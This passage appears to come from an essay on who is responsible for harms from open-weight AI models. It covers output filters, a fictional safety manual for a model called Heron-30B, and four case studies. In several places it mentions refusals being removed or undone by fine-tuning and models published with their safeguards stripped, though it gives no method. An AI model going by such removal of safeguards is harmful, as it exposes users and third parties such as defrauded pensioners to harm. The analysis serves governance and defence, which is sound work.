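The evidence for a filter is weaker than the evidence for the panda, because the panda's rules compare numbers with thresholds, while a filter is usually a neural network with its own errors. Suppose a fine-tuned model complies with 40% of harmful requests and the filter misses 5% of all harmful requests. If the two fail independently, 2% of harmful requests get through, but if the model complies with every request the filter misses, 5% do. McDermid and colleagues warn that systems built from the same base model or trained on the same data may share weaknesses, so an integrator should choose a filter from a different model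 family and test the model and filter together.

A filter also has trouble detecting omissions. It can block dangerous advice but may pass a polite and accurate answer that fails to tell someone with chest pain to call an ambulance. The panda has the same weakness when openpilot fails to send a braking command.

Protection that the user cannot remove has to come from elsewhere. Email scanners catch phishing messages whether a person or a model wrote them, and companies that make DNA to order can check their customers' orders. Researchers are also working on encrypting a model's weights so that it runs only after an authorised party unlocks it. According to Tse and colleagues, nobody has yet demonstrated this at the scale of the largest models. A model locked in this way would also be much less open than today's open-weight models.

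### A one-page safety manual

A safety manual for an open-weight model could fit on one page. The example below is structured like a component supplier's manual and uses several of the recommendations by Williams and colleagues, including clear version numbers, supplied tests and a way to report incidents. The model, Heron-30B, and all the figures are fictional.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Version | Heron-30B, release 2.1, with a checksum for the weight files. This manual covers no other version. |
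| Assumed use | Answering adults' questions in English or German, with a person reading each answer before anyone acts on it. |
| Untested uses | Medical or legal decisions, products for children, control of vehicles or machines. |
| Test results for this version | Complied with 38 of 5,000 harmful requests. Refused 210 of 5,000 harmless ones. |
| Results after trial fine-tuning | In 12 runs on four harmless data sets, compliance with harmful requests ranged from 1% to 52%. |
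| Worst-case test | With its refusals removed and after training on specialist data, the model stayed below the developer's danger limits for biology and hacking. Do not rely on this result after adding more specialist data or a longer training run than the developer used. |
| Assumptions of use | The integrator runs the supplied filter, keeps logs for 90 days and requires human approval before the system sends, buys or deletes anything. |
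| After any change to the weights, including merging and compression | Disregard the refusal results above. Run the supplied tests on both the original and the changed model, then test cases from the intended use. |
| Known faults | Refusals weaken in long conversations. Drug doses are often wrong. |
| Labelling | Name Heron-30B 2.1 as the starting point and describe the training data. |
| Incidents and corrections | Report incidents to the developer and subscribe to its notices. The developer will publish corrected releases until December 2028. |
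| What the developer cannot do | Withdraw copies, see how people use them or correct a fine-tuned version. |

The entry on trial fine-tuning is probably the most useful, because a hotel with no AI specialists can learn from it that fine-tuning on harmless data can undo the model's refusals. The entry also makes the model look fragile, so a developer may prefer to leave it out unless a regulator or a large customer insists.

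The hotel's chatbot would violate the assumed use from the start, because nobody checks its answers before guests see them. Like a carmaker in that position, the hotel would have to either resolve the mismatch, perhaps by limiting the chatbot to questions about rooms and bookings, or choose another model.

Tse and colleagues cite evidence that limits on a model's use often disappear when people upload modified versions of it, and a safety manual could easily disappear in the same way.

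### Four cases

A hospital fine-tunes a model on its emergency department's old notes to suggest how urgently each new patient needs a doctor. A woman arrives with nausea and back pain, which can be signs of a heart attack. In the old notes, staff often rated such patients as less urgent. The model gives her a similar rating, and she waits four hours.

The hospital could have prevented this by testing the assistant on past heart attacks with unusual symptoms, since it knew how the assistant would be used and had the notes. The original developer could not have known how one hospital had rated its patients. The hospital may have had evidence of good overall accuracy, but that is a poor guide to accuracy on a small group. To show that the assistant misses fewer than one in 100 such heart attacks, the hospital would need to test it on 300 without a miss. A department that sees 60 a year would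 need five years of records or the help of other hospitals.

A software company may have fine-tuned the model that the hospital put into use. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider* (2026) describes how several parties in a supply chain can each influence a system's behaviour, which makes it hard to say who should fix a fault. A development interface agreement would work well here, because the hospital and the company already have a contract and can write down who tests what.

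In the next case, a company retrains an open driving network for a different city. McDermid and colleagues ask whether a network that drives safely in France would do so in Germany, where the same road sign might be a different size. Suppose the network recognises a sign 75 cm wide from 100 m away. If recognition depends on how large the sign appears in the camera image, the network recognises a 60 cm version only from 80 m, and at 50 km/h the car has 1.4 seconds less to respond. The company collects local footage and retrains the network. The retrained network recognises the signs in time but is worse at spotting cyclists at dusk, and a car hits one.

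The company could have prevented the crash by rerunning the old scenarios on the new network and then watching a few cars closely before expanding. It had evidence about signs in the new city, but the original developer's miles no longer counted as evidence for the retrained network. The developer should have published where it collected its training data, but it did not retrain the network or approve it for the road. By the argument from driving software, the company is clearly responsible, at least where it needs an authority's approval. If a private owner had retrained the network for their own car, nobody might have checked it, as with an openpilot fork.

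The third case involves a merged model, which is made by combining the weights of several fine-tuned models, often by averaging them, with no further training. A hobbyist downloads a merged model whose page does not name the models it came from, and sets it up as a free household adviser for the neighbours. One of them follows its advice to mix two cleaning products, and the fumes put her in hospital.

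The hobbyist could have asked the model a few dozen questions about household dangers first, or chosen one with a known origin. The person who merged it could have named its parent models. Nobody had any evidence about the merged model itself, and even good test results for every parent would not have carried over to it. Thousands of versions with deliberately removed safeguards are available on Hugging Face, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models ever be safe*, and one parent might have been among them. Researchers can sometimes work out which original a model descends from, though Tse and colleagues note that a determined person can defeat these methods.

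Under this argument, the hobbyist is responsible, but that may not help the neighbour much. The hobbyist may have no money, and the EU's product-liability rules do not cover a free service run outside any business. The hosting site is better placed to prevent such accidents. Partnership on AI (2024), a coalition of companies and non-profits, addresses its guidance on open models to hosting services, among others. A site could require uploaders to name the parents of a merged model, and could label the model as untested if they do not. Some uploaders would lie, but the hobbyist would have had a warning.

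In the last case, someone removes a model's refusals, trains it on stolen bank letters and publishes the result. A fraudster with no technical skill downloads it and tricks pensioners into transferring their savings. Tse and colleagues regard this as a central danger of open weights, because one skilled person can supply many unskilled ones.

The person who fine-tuned the model and the fraudster are plainly to blame, though the police may not find them. The hosting site could have removed the model, and the banks could have stopped some of the payments. Whether the original developer should have prevented the fraud depends on what its release added to the tools criminals already had. Other models could already write convincing letters, and a model that had kept its refusals might have written them too, since nothing in the letters has to reveal the fraud.

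The answer could change if the model had let the fraudster break into a bank's network when no other available tool could. The developer's worst-case test would then be the main evidence, and a developer that had not run one would have published the model without knowing what it could do. Even then, Buytaert would let governments block a release only on clear evidence that the release would make catastrophic harm much easier and that blocking it would reduce the danger.

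Tse and colleagues treat responsibility for harmful modifications as an open question. Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verifiable examples of harm from modified models, possibly because it is hard to prove that the modification caused the harm. Police and regulators could make this easier to prove by recording which model and version an offender used.
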